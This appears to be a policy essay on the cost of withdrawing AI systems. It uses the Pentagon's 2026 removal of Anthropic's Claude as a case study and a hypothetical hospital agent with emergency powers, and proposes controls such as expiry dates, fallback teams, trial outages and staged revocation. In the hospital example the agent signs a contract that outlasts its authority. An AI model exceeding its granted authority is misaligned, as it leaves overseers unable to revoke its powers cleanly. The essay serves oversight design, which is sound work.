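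On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic tools in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had provided for this in a memo of 6 March, which gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products but allowed exemptions for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative". That condition describes an irreducible system in Shelby's framework. Any unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it.

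*Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that the same memo told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. A system's importance was therefore a reason to remove Claude from it early, but also a possible reason to keep Claude there longer. A hospital that revokes its agent's powers in stages would have the same difficulty with urgent blood tests, where both a mistake by the agent and a slow fallback would do the most harm.

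### What made removal costly

Named sources mostly described the work of replacing Claude. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, called the cost substantial and expected productivity to fall. He said certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. His estimate appeared in a March Reuters report in Air Force Times, which also quoted an anonymous contractor who expected recertification to take months.

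Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". A source close to Palantir told the same magazine that swapping one model for another is simple. Both can be right, because an engineer can install a new model quickly but still have to wait for permission to use it and for someone to rebuild the software around it.

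Kahn also pointed to a drawback of switching that would not appear in any budget. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers need a second look. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The hospital supervisor has similarly learned which of the agent's routings to double-check, but she would need that knowledge less if people took over the routing.

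Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, thought most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. Their software might contain open-source code from Anthropic, for example. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that software firms also subcontract to each other, so a user may not know that a program relies on Claude. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors about three weeks to find every use of Anthropic's products, and another month to remove them.

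Almost all the complaints about losing Claude came from people who stayed anonymous because they were not authorised to speak publicly. One official told Reuters that staff were now using Microsoft Excel for some jobs that Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. Another said that developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code but should not rely on a single tool. Developers also stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data.

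These complaints describe two kinds of loss. Rebuilding an agent that already worked is a lock-in cost. Going back to Excel is a forgone benefit if staff used Excel before they had Claude, and a lock-in cost only if they have become worse at it since.

In March, an IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question, though this is one person's opinion. The contractor also said career IT staff hated the ban because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI, which suggests that the effort they had already put into adoption was a reason to resist it.

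### Staff who waited for a settlement

A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to create new workflows. Each new workflow would have added to the work of removal. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months were up. Contractors were considering whether to commit to another vendor or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

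Waiting may have been sensible for each of them. Suppose that replacing Claude would cost an agency $2 million and its managers see a 40% chance of a settlement. If they start now, they spend the $2 million whatever happens. If they wait, they have a 60% chance of having to do the work anyway, in a hurry. Waiting is cheaper on average unless the hurry would add more than about $1.3 million to the bill. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out any risk from using Claude in the meantime.)

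The lawsuits gave people another reason to wait. Breaking Defense pointed out in July that if the government lost, a judge could require agencies and contractors to undo much of the removal work. The hospital can avoid some of this by making its decision to demote the agent final.

Pentagon staff could not resist the removal of Claude indefinitely. One official called the change wasteful but said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

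### Three deadlines

Whether the Pentagon missed its deadline depends on which deadline we use. Hegseth's six months ended on 27 August. Davies counted her 180 days from 6 March and then, in a nearly identical second memo, from 2 April. Breaking Defense noticed one important change in the second memo, which no longer described Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

| Source of the deadline | Date | Days from the deadline to 5 October |
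|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | 27 August | 39 |
| Davies's first memo | 2 September | 33 |
| Davies's second memo | 29 September | 6 |

The table runs to 5 October because the BBC reported that day that the Pentagon had confirmed it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Korean news story *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The last use may have been some days earlier. 정 describes the removal as about two months behind its end-of-August target, but 5 October is little more than one month after that target.

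Dependence did not cause all of this delay. After Davies's second memo, the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors is dated 9 July, when 98 of the 180 days had passed, though some contractors seem to have heard earlier. Nobody has explained why this took so long. Large organisations may simply be this slow to pass on instructions, and the Air Force would probably have taken as long to remove a product that nobody much wanted.

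Extending the deadline also makes meeting the final date a poor test of how easy the removal was. An organisation that roughly meets a deadline it extended by a month has still taken about a month longer than it first promised.

### Did Claude leave Maven months earlier?

On 10 September Michael told reporters that the transition was about 90% complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

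Several of the BBC's sources, however, said the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the BBC's report. The work they described, sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify possible targets, sounds very much like Maven. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integration is painful.

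Some of this fits Michael's account, since he had said in September that about a tenth of the work remained, but the accounts conflict over Maven. Claude may still have been doing similar work in a different system, or Michael may have counted Maven as finished once a replacement model was available, while some units kept using the old one. It is also possible that one side is wrong.

Michael spoke on the record, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in reporting a smooth exit. The BBC relied on several anonymous sources, and it is hard to tell how much of the system each could see. Records of which model Maven called on each date would settle the question, but the Pentagon would have to release them.

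The hospital could have the same argument on day 91. The laboratory manager may report the routing as "moved" to technicians because one is on duty every shift, even though wards still send urgent orders to the agent. If the hospital decides beforehand that "moved" means the agent has handled no orders for a week, anyone can check the report against the log.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
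|---|---|---|
| Removal within six months | Trump and Hegseth | About 90% complete two weeks after that deadline, according to Michael |
| More than a month to start moving off the tools in use against Iran | Cameron Stanley | Compatible with Michael's account of Maven, and with the BBC's sources |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Joe Saunders | Pentagon officials said Claude was gone after about seven months |
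| Minimal disruption | Emil Michael | He later said the move had "been great", but some users had described lost work |

Saunders's forecast looks too pessimistic, but it was about replacing one system with another, and putting a new model into Maven may have needed less certification than a whole new platform. The Pentagon also had a head start. Michael said in early March that the department had already brought xAI into its classified work, and OpenAI had signed a deal within hours of the blacklisting. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that seven companies had agreements covering classified networks by 1 May. The Pentagon may also have shortened its security reviews to meet the deadline, which would have saved months but added risk. The dates alone don't show whether it did.

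Michael had argued at a defence conference that the transition would be easier because the department was adopting other AI systems, according to MeriTalk. In September he said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. If that is true of most users, the Pentagon lost little by switching, and the main burden was the work of making the switch. But he didn't cite a survey or a test, and he was comparing Claude with newer models than the ones available in March.

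At the September conference where Michael spoke, an anonymous official told Vincent about paying for Claude at home and doing in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, where users couldn't, for example, build agents or connect the model to an email inbox. Claude would have been just as slow under the same restrictions, so the twelvefold difference doesn't measure what the Pentagon lost by removing it.

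### What the removal shows about dependence

Dependence on Claude delayed its removal and made it more expensive, but did not prevent it. The Pentagon had two advantages that many organisations would lack. Several rival companies wanted the work, and the order came from the president, so staff who disagreed could slow the change but not stop it. The hospital might have only one vendor, and the manager in charge of demoting the agent may be the person who most wants to keep it.

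The Pentagon also had disadvantages, since it was fighting a war and needed security approval for every change to its classified networks. So it isn't obvious whether a hospital would find removing an AI system easier or harder, and it would be wrong to treat seven months as typical.

The case also does not show how much risk an organisation will accept to avoid disruption. Davies's first memo warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", yet the military kept using Claude in combat operations for months. Leaders may have believed the warning but thought an abrupt removal would be worse, or they may not have believed it, which would have made continuing to use Claude an easy choice.

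There is serious disagreement about whether the risk label was justified. In a brief to the appeals court, 17 former national security officials argued that it was a pretext, as Vincent (2026) reported in October. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". But the appeals court's majority found the designation reasonable and took seriously the possibility that a heavily restricted model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. That danger exists only because the operation depends on the model.

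### Why demoting an agent is a different problem

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models but kept using AI for the same work. Michael said that relying on only one model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind its rivals. On 31 August the department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil alongside Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Having several models protects the military if one company refuses or fails to supply its model. It would not help if commanders decided that no AI should sort potential targets, because human analysts would then have to sort around a thousand a day, and the removal of Claude did not test whether they could.

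Claude's role was also narrower than that of the hospital's agent. Kahn described the military as using it more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and said it wasn't connected to systems that could launch a weapon or otherwise act in the real world. Reuters reported that developers had built agents with it, so practice may have varied. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude was making contracts with suppliers or passing permissions to other organisations' software. A removal like this one is therefore little evidence of how hard it would be to unwind an agent's commitments.

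Demoting the hospital's agent should be easier in one way than removing Claude from military systems. The Pentagon and its contractors had to find every product that contained anything from Anthropic. The hospital can leave its agent running and keep the same vendor, so it only has to find what the agent did with four powers.

The Pentagon adopted Claude through ordinary contracts over more than a year, not as a temporary emergency measure, and set a date for its removal only after falling out with Anthropic. The hospital, by contrast, knew on day 1 that it meant to take the powers back, so it could have kept a fallback ready from the start. When the Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic, it was still negotiating with the company's rivals over classified work, Axios reported.

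There is also no full public account of what the removal cost. The $200 million contract and the Maven-related contracts, which may be worth more than $1 billion, show how much business was involved but not how much switching cost. An estimate would have to include the hours developers spent rebuilding workflows, the security reviews, and the work that staff did more slowly or not at all while they waited.

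The official's remark about Excel describes the closest thing to demotion in this episode. In those jobs, people took work back from the AI and did it by hand, but the reports give no figures for how long it took them or how many mistakes they made.

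## How to keep demotion affordable

Unlike the Pentagon, the hospital can start preparing for the withdrawal on day 1, while preparation is easy. The measures in this table mostly lower one of the three parts of the lock-in cost: the switching work (*S*), the unwinding of commitments (*K*), or the shortfall while the fallback recovers.

| When | Measure | What it lowers | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
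| Before the grant | Narrow scope, with an expiry date for each power | *S*, *K* and the daily harm, *h* | Established in computer security |
| | A named fallback team | Shortfall | Established in continuity planning |
| | Contract limits and termination clauses | *K* | Established in purchasing |
| During the grant | Register of dependencies and commitments | *S* and *K* | EU banks must register technology contracts |
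| | Shifts worked without the agent | Shortfall and *S* | Recommended for AI agents, untested |
| | Short trial demotions | *S* and hidden dependencies | Similar to planned outages at Google |
| | A second supplier or tool | *S* and the vendor's bargaining power | Established in purchasing |
| | Control handoffs and revocability records | *S* and hidden dependencies | Proposed, untested |
| At the end | Staged demotion, with monitoring | Shortfall and damage from surprises | Established for software changes |
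| | Notice to suppliers and handover of open work | *K* | Established when staff leave |
| | Separate rights to restrict and to restore | Pressure to give the powers back | Proposed, untested |

Even the established measures have no published test on an AI agent that held temporary emergency powers.

### Limits to set before the grant

Management gave the agent its four powers in a single decision, but could have decided on each separately. Isolating infected machines is urgent on day 1 but pointless once technicians have rebuilt the servers. If each power expires on its own date, a manager can renew order routing without also renewing purchasing. Narrow powers also give the agent fewer systems in which to create jobs and credentials. However, an agent that has to ask before using a new laboratory will be slower in the week when speed matters most.

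The fallback team should be a list of named people. The hospital needs six technicians to route orders at peak times, so it could name six, state how quickly each can return, and require the laboratory manager's signature before anyone on the list transfers or a vacancy on it goes unfilled. The six can do other work until they are needed. Without such a rule, the hospital went from eight available technicians to four.

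Limits on the agent's contracts should match the length of its grant of authority. The agent signed a courier contract that ran until day 180, although its authority was due to end on day 90. Management could bar it from signing anything that outlasts the current grant, or require a clause that lets the hospital leave on 14 days' notice. The courier firm may charge for such a clause. If it would cut the hospital's loss on the contract from 40 units to 5, the clause is worth up to 35 units when demotion is certain, and up to 17.5 when the chance of demotion is 50%.

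### Exit duties for European banks

European banks and insurers already have to plan how they would leave a technology provider before they buy its services. Article 28 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires a financial firm to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, failing to meet its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house.

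Article 30 requires the contract to include termination rights, minimum notice periods and an adequate transition period, during which the provider keeps supplying the service while the firm moves. The Act has applied since January 2025, and Shelby points out that it covers AI systems that support a financial service.

The Act does not apply to hospitals, and copying it would leave two gaps. A bank can meet the duty with a plan to move to another provider, but that would leave a hospital just as reliant on an agent, so the hospital needs a plan to bring the work in-house. The transition period is also useful only if the service is safe to use in the meantime. If the hospital is demoting its agent for sending urgent samples to closed laboratories, another month of the same service is no help, and the technicians have to be ready to take over that night.

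As a last resort, regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of a critical provider. Under the Act, they must consider whether stopping would endanger the bank's operations, and must give the bank the time it needs to carry out its exit plan. So dependence can slow even a withdrawal that regulators have ordered, though a bank with a tested plan should need less time.

### Why an expiry date alone invites renewal

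An expiry date makes withdrawal the default, but managers will accept withdrawal only if somebody else can do the work when the powers expire. If the technicians can't route the orders on day 30, a manager who lets the powers lapse will be blamed for late blood results. Renewal is safer for the manager, because any harm it leads to may never be traced to that decision. It will be safer still on day 60 if nobody uses the extra month to repair the fallback.

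In March 2020, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) gave clinicians an emergency power to prescribe controlled drugs by video to patients they had never examined in person. It then extended the permission four times. In the *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), DEA gives as one reason that patients and providers "have come to rely on" it.

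The first extension, in May 2023, was promising because it would have stopped reliance from growing before ending it. Clinicians could take on new patients by video until that November and keep prescribing to existing ones for another year. But in October 2023 the second extension replaced this with a general extension to the end of 2024, so clinicians could keep adding patients. In 2024 they issued more than 7 million prescriptions for controlled drugs without a prior examination, about 16% of the total at 258 organisations, according to unpublished figures that DEA cites.

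DEA proposed permanent rules in March 2023, received more than 38,000 comments, and proposed another set in January 2025. But as the December 2025 deadline approached, it had no replacement ready and judged that too little time remained to consult on one. It could also see what an abrupt end might do, because Medicare's telehealth waivers had lapsed for 41 days that autumn and telemedicine visits under traditional Medicare had fallen by 24% in the first 17 days.

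The permission is now permanent, but narrower. The DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) requires clinicians to obtain a special registration and keep more records. The new system starts on 1 January 2027, and a temporary authority runs alongside it until 15 August.

Some of the patients' potential losses were forgone benefits. Backus (2026), in *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*, quotes a Las Vegas psychiatrist with a patient in rural Nevada who might have faced a six-hour drive to continue treatment. That drive was just as long before the pandemic. The backlog that DEA feared is closer to lock-in, because patients who had joined over several years would all have needed an in-person appointment at about the same time.

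The hospital could require every renewal request to include the results of a recent trial of the fallback. If the trial went badly, the renewal should include the staff and money to fix the problem. The hospital could also follow the example of the first DEA extension and, from day 60, let the agent keep routing orders to the laboratories it already uses but not add new ones.

### Google's planned outages

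While the agent holds emergency powers, the hospital needs a register of everything that relies on the agent and everything the agent has promised. Shelby makes such a register the first step in managing AI dependencies, but warns that it is often incomplete because vendors embed AI in their products and project teams add it to workflows without telling whoever keeps the register. The hospital could make its purchasing system reject any of the agent's orders that aren't in the register, but it can't enforce registration this way for a ward screen that reads the agent's status file.

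Google found a way to expose dependencies like that one. Its Chubby service coordinates programs on many computers, for example by controlling which of them may change a shared file. The worldwide version of Chubby failed so rarely that engineers on other teams built software assuming it never would. When it did fail, their services failed too, often in ways the public could see.

The engineers who run Chubby responded by taking it down on purpose. If real failures haven't used up the downtime permitted by its quarterly availability target, they cause an outage. A team that depends on Chubby too heavily finds out soon after adding the dependency, while it is still easy to remove. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in Google's book on running large services, explains that users rely on the performance they actually get, whatever the provider has promised.

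The same chapter advises against basing a target on current performance. The hospital did this when it shortened its turnaround target to match the agent's speed. It would have done better to keep the old target and tell the wards on day 1 that the agent would be available 95% of the time. Technicians could then route orders by hand for one eight-hour shift a week, which is just under 5% of the week, without breaking any promise.

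Google also suggests throttling some requests so that users don't get used to exceptional speed, but a hospital can't hold back finished blood results for that reason.

Planned outages are established practice for Chubby, although Google gives no figures for how many bad dependencies they have exposed. A trial outage on the 12th would also miss a hospital program that reads the agent's data only at the end of the month. Google's engineers can usually rewrite their software after a bad outage, but a ward that discovers it needs more technicians can't hire them itself.

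### Practising without the agent

Research on oversight supports the weekly manual shift. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that staff regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions. They worry that people who no longer know the work can't judge what the agent does. They draw on earlier studies of automation and have not tested the full set of recommendations on teams that use agents.

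One shift a week gives technicians practice on only about 5% of orders. In one simulation, even practice on 20% left people's skill below a third of the maximum, so the shift may do little for skill. It is more useful for checking that the six technicians can still leave their other work, that the phone numbers are right, and that the outside laboratories still accept orders by phone.

Technicians can get extra practice without delaying any samples. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that it doesn't sway them. A technician could write down where she would send each of 20 orders and then compare her choices with the agent's. The hospital would learn how often they disagree and, once the results are back, who was right. This exercise won't show how she copes when 60 orders arrive in an hour and a laboratory doesn't answer the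 phone.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) proposes a harder test for software teams, called a "blind takeover". A qualified person who has not taken part in the daily work must identify the system's current state, stop the agents, deploy a fix, restore service, explain how the system is built and take responsibility for it. The examiners record whether she succeeds, how long she takes, how many undocumented dependencies she finds and how long she needs to recover the necessary permissions.

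The hospital could invite a technician from another site and give her only the written procedure and the register. If she misses the Thursday arrangement with the regional laboratory's dispatcher, somebody should add it to the register. Wang and Liu predict that organisations that do well on such tests will hand over responsibility faster and recover at lower cost, but nobody has yet checked this.

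A second supplier makes the vendor easier to replace, and Shelby recommends software that lets a firm change the AI model without rebuilding everything connected to it. A simpler tool might help with demotion, though a second agent wouldn't. A program that follows fixed rules to send each order to the nearest open laboratory would make worse choices than the agent, but it could take the easy orders and leave the difficult ones to the technicians.

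### Control handoffs and revocability records

The hospital can lose control of the agent during the grant without anyone deliberately removing it. When diversions needed advance approval, the approvers could stop one by refusing to sign. After management replaced advance approval with an evening list of diversions, the approvers could object only after the van had left.

Han and Boyle would require a control handoff before such a change. The organisation first tests that a new control blocks the unwanted effect without interrupting the necessary service. It then authorises the supervisor to use the new control, carries over any restrictions already in force, and only then retires the old control. At the hospital, the software team could build a switch that holds all of the agent's diversions, test it on a quiet evening and give it to the duty supervisor. Management could then safely drop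 the advance approvals.

They also propose a revocability record, which sets out why the organisation believes a control will work and what would make it check again. This is an invented record for order routing.

| Part of the record | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Intervention | The order system holds the agent's diversions, and technicians route orders by phone |
| Effect it blocks | The agent sending samples to outside laboratories |
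| Assumptions | Every diversion goes through the order system, and six technicians are available |
| Evidence | A two-hour trial on day 45 |
| Service to preserve | At least 75 units a day |
| Reasons to recheck | A technician leaves, or the agent gains a new tool, laboratory or helper program |

Staff would consult this record before they change anything, unlike an audit log, which is for looking back. Whoever proposes an update has to state which controls it preserves, replaces or leaves in doubt. If the hospital had kept such a record from the start, the resignation on day 40 would have triggered a recheck. Han and Boyle add that the agents' own reports about who holds authority are not enough evidence, because the control is meant to restrict those agents.

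Both ideas are untested. Han and Boyle want to compare explicit handoffs with options that need fewer resources, such as a fixed gate or a periodic review. If those options work equally well, a hospital should use them.

### Taking the powers back in stages

The agent should lose its purchasing authority first, because every new contract adds to *K*. A week or two before that, a named member of staff should write to each supplier in the register to say when the agent's authority will end and who will replace it, and ask for a reply. The same person can then take over the open work, starting with unaccepted offers, while the agent still has permission to cancel bookings under supervision.

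Order routing needs more care. Wang and Liu describe four steps for reducing an agent's autonomy when something goes wrong: acting alone, acting with human approval, only reading, and stopping. In a planned demotion, the agent might spend a few days proposing routes for technicians to approve, then only watch and warn of mistakes. Approval could easily become a formality, as it did in the first week of the emergency. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether people catch them, which the hospital could do with dummy orders.

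Software companies introduce risky changes gradually for a similar reason. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a change to how YouTube stored temporary copies of data. Engineers were fairly sure it was harmless, but it crippled the site for 13 minutes. Google advises trying every change on a small part of the system first. The hospital could hand over one laboratory at a time, after working out which programs should lose their authority at each step.

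Staff then have to watch for what breaks, and for powers that should have ended but haven't. Wards won't report leftover powers, so the hospital should look through its logs for attempts to use the old grant. On the first morning, it should also phone the owner of each system in the register, and it should keep watching until at least one month-end has passed.

If the laboratory falls behind, somebody will ask to restore the agent's powers. Han and Boyle suggest separating the right to restrict an agent from the right to restore its powers, since restricting it requires less evidence. Restrictions approved in advance would take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards, while restoring powers would require new evidence and independent approval. At the hospital, the duty supervisor could suspend routing at three in the morning, but the laboratory manager couldn't restore it on her own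 to meet her turnaround target.

They offer this as a default for debate, and one good objection is that a supervisor who knows that restarting the agent will take three days of meetings may hesitate to stop it on a suspicion. The hospital could reduce that reluctance by promising an independent decision within a few hours.

### The day-90 decision with the measures in place

Suppose the hospital had taken these measures from day 1, at a cost of 2 units a day. The numbers are again invented. The agent is still worth 100 units a day and the old arrangement 80, so the forgone benefit over the 90-day planning horizon is 1,800.

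| Demotion on day 90 | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Switching work, *S* | 120 | 80 |
| Unwinding commitments, *K* | 80 | 40 |
| Fallback, *v*<sub>F</sub> | starts at 50, recovers in 60 days | starts at 72, recovers in 20 days |
| Sum of daily shortfalls | 900 | 80 |
| **Lock-in cost, *L*** | **1,100** | **200** |
| Cost of demotion, *C* | 2,900 | 2,000 |
| Break-even daily harm, *h*\* | 32.2 | 22.2 |

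Most of the saving comes from the fallback. It starts 8 units below the old arrangement and closes the gap steadily over 20 days, so the average shortfall is 4 and the total is 80. The termination clause could lower *K* by cutting the loss on the courier contract from 40 to 5, and warning the regional laboratory early that its overflow work will end could save another 5.

The agent's expected harm is still 25 a day, or 2,250 over the horizon. That is less than the 2,900 that demotion would cost without the measures but more than the 2,000 it costs with them, so the hospital now demotes the agent. Given this harm, the vendor could have charged about 7 units a day more without the measures before demotion became the better option, but with them it would have to charge almost 3 units a day less to keep the agent in its wider role.

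The measures cost 180 units over 90 days and reduce the lock-in cost by 900 units. Counting only that saving, their expected benefit exceeds their cost if the chance of demotion is above 20% (180/900).

This calculation assumes that the hospital would demote the agent with or without the measures, as it would over a one-year horizon. Managers who look only 90 days ahead would otherwise have kept the agent and never incurred the 1,100. For them, the measures are worth 250 units, the difference between 2,250 units of harm and 2,000 units of demotion cost. That covers the 180 only if they are at least 72% sure on day 1 that things will turn out this way. However, neither calculation includes the value of having technicians ready if the agent breaks down on day 70.

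The estimate that these measures cost 2 a day is also uncertain. If technicians deliver 75 units of value a day when the agent would deliver 100, one manual shift a week loses an average of about 1.2 a day. That leaves 0.8 for everything else, which is enough only if the fallback team does useful work between manual shifts. If the hospital has to pay a technician to wait, and the measures cost 5 a day, the chance of demotion has to exceed 50% for them to be worthwhile. At 10 a day, they cost as much as they could save.

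The measures also don't prevent short-sighted renewals. Over a 30-day horizon the break-even harm is still 26.7, so managers who judge each renewal over 30 days will keep the agent. Demotion now breaks even after 40 days, compared with 220 before, so managers have to look at least 40 days ahead to see its benefit.

Staging the handover can also keep service from falling below the hospital's floor of 75. If the fallback took every order at once, service would start at 72 and stay below the floor for about a week. If technicians take half of the orders on day 90, service averages 86. By day 100 the fallback has reached 76 and they can take the rest, provided they improve as fast on half the orders as they would on all of them. During those ten days the agent does 125 units of harm on its half of the orders, but the hospital keeps 100 units of the agent's advantage. Without the measures, staging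 could still keep service at the floor, but the handover would last until day 140.

### When rehearsals should wait

The main objection is that rehearsals take staff away from an emergency, and that a trial demotion can hurt someone. In the first week the hospital has no working telephones and patients are arriving, so a manager who pulls technicians off urgent work to practise for day 90 has her priorities wrong.

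Some measures are quick enough to take on day 1. Management needs an hour to name the fallback team, set the expiry dates and limit the agent's contracts. The agent can fill in its own entries in the register from the start, and staff can check them later.

Manual shifts should wait until the phones and laboratory systems work. In the example, the measures prevent an average of about 10 units of lock-in a day, so postponing all of them for a week adds about 70 units. If there is an even chance of demotion, the expected loss is 35 units. The hospital should postpone the measures if the staff would do more than 35 units of good elsewhere that week. They almost certainly would in the first week, and probably wouldn't in the sixth. An early delay also adds less lock-in than the average, because all eight technicians are still there until day 10.

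Trial demotions should wait longer. Until the servers are back, a trial would mostly measure the damage from the ransomware. The hospital should also postpone a trial if an outside laboratory has closed or blood is running short. While it waits, it remains uncertain about hidden dependencies. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of breaking an unknown program added 1,000 units to the expected cost of demotion and made it look like a bad idea. With the lock-in cost down to 200, demotion would gain 1,625 units over a year, so it would still be worthwhile after subtracting the 1,000.

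The average loss from a two-hour trial with the fallback at 72 is only about 2 units, but a late urgent result could still harm a patient. The first trials should therefore use routine orders, with the agent on standby and someone present who can end the trial immediately. Staff can practise urgent orders with dummy samples. During a trial, staff may put off routine work until the agent returns, as the diary-keepers in South Korea did, so the hospital should count any backlog at the end as part of the result.

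The final handover can also wait if a second attack begins. Each day of delay then adds about 5 units of net harm, which is the agent's harm minus its advantage, plus any new lock-in that builds up.

Never running a trial is also risky, because the technicians' first attempt will then come on the night the agent fails, with urgent samples included and nothing on standby. Google calls an outage "a terrible opportunity" to try a risky procedure for the first time. Every postponed trial should get a new date and a named person responsible for it. After two postponements, managers should treat the fallback as unproven and say so in the next renewal request.
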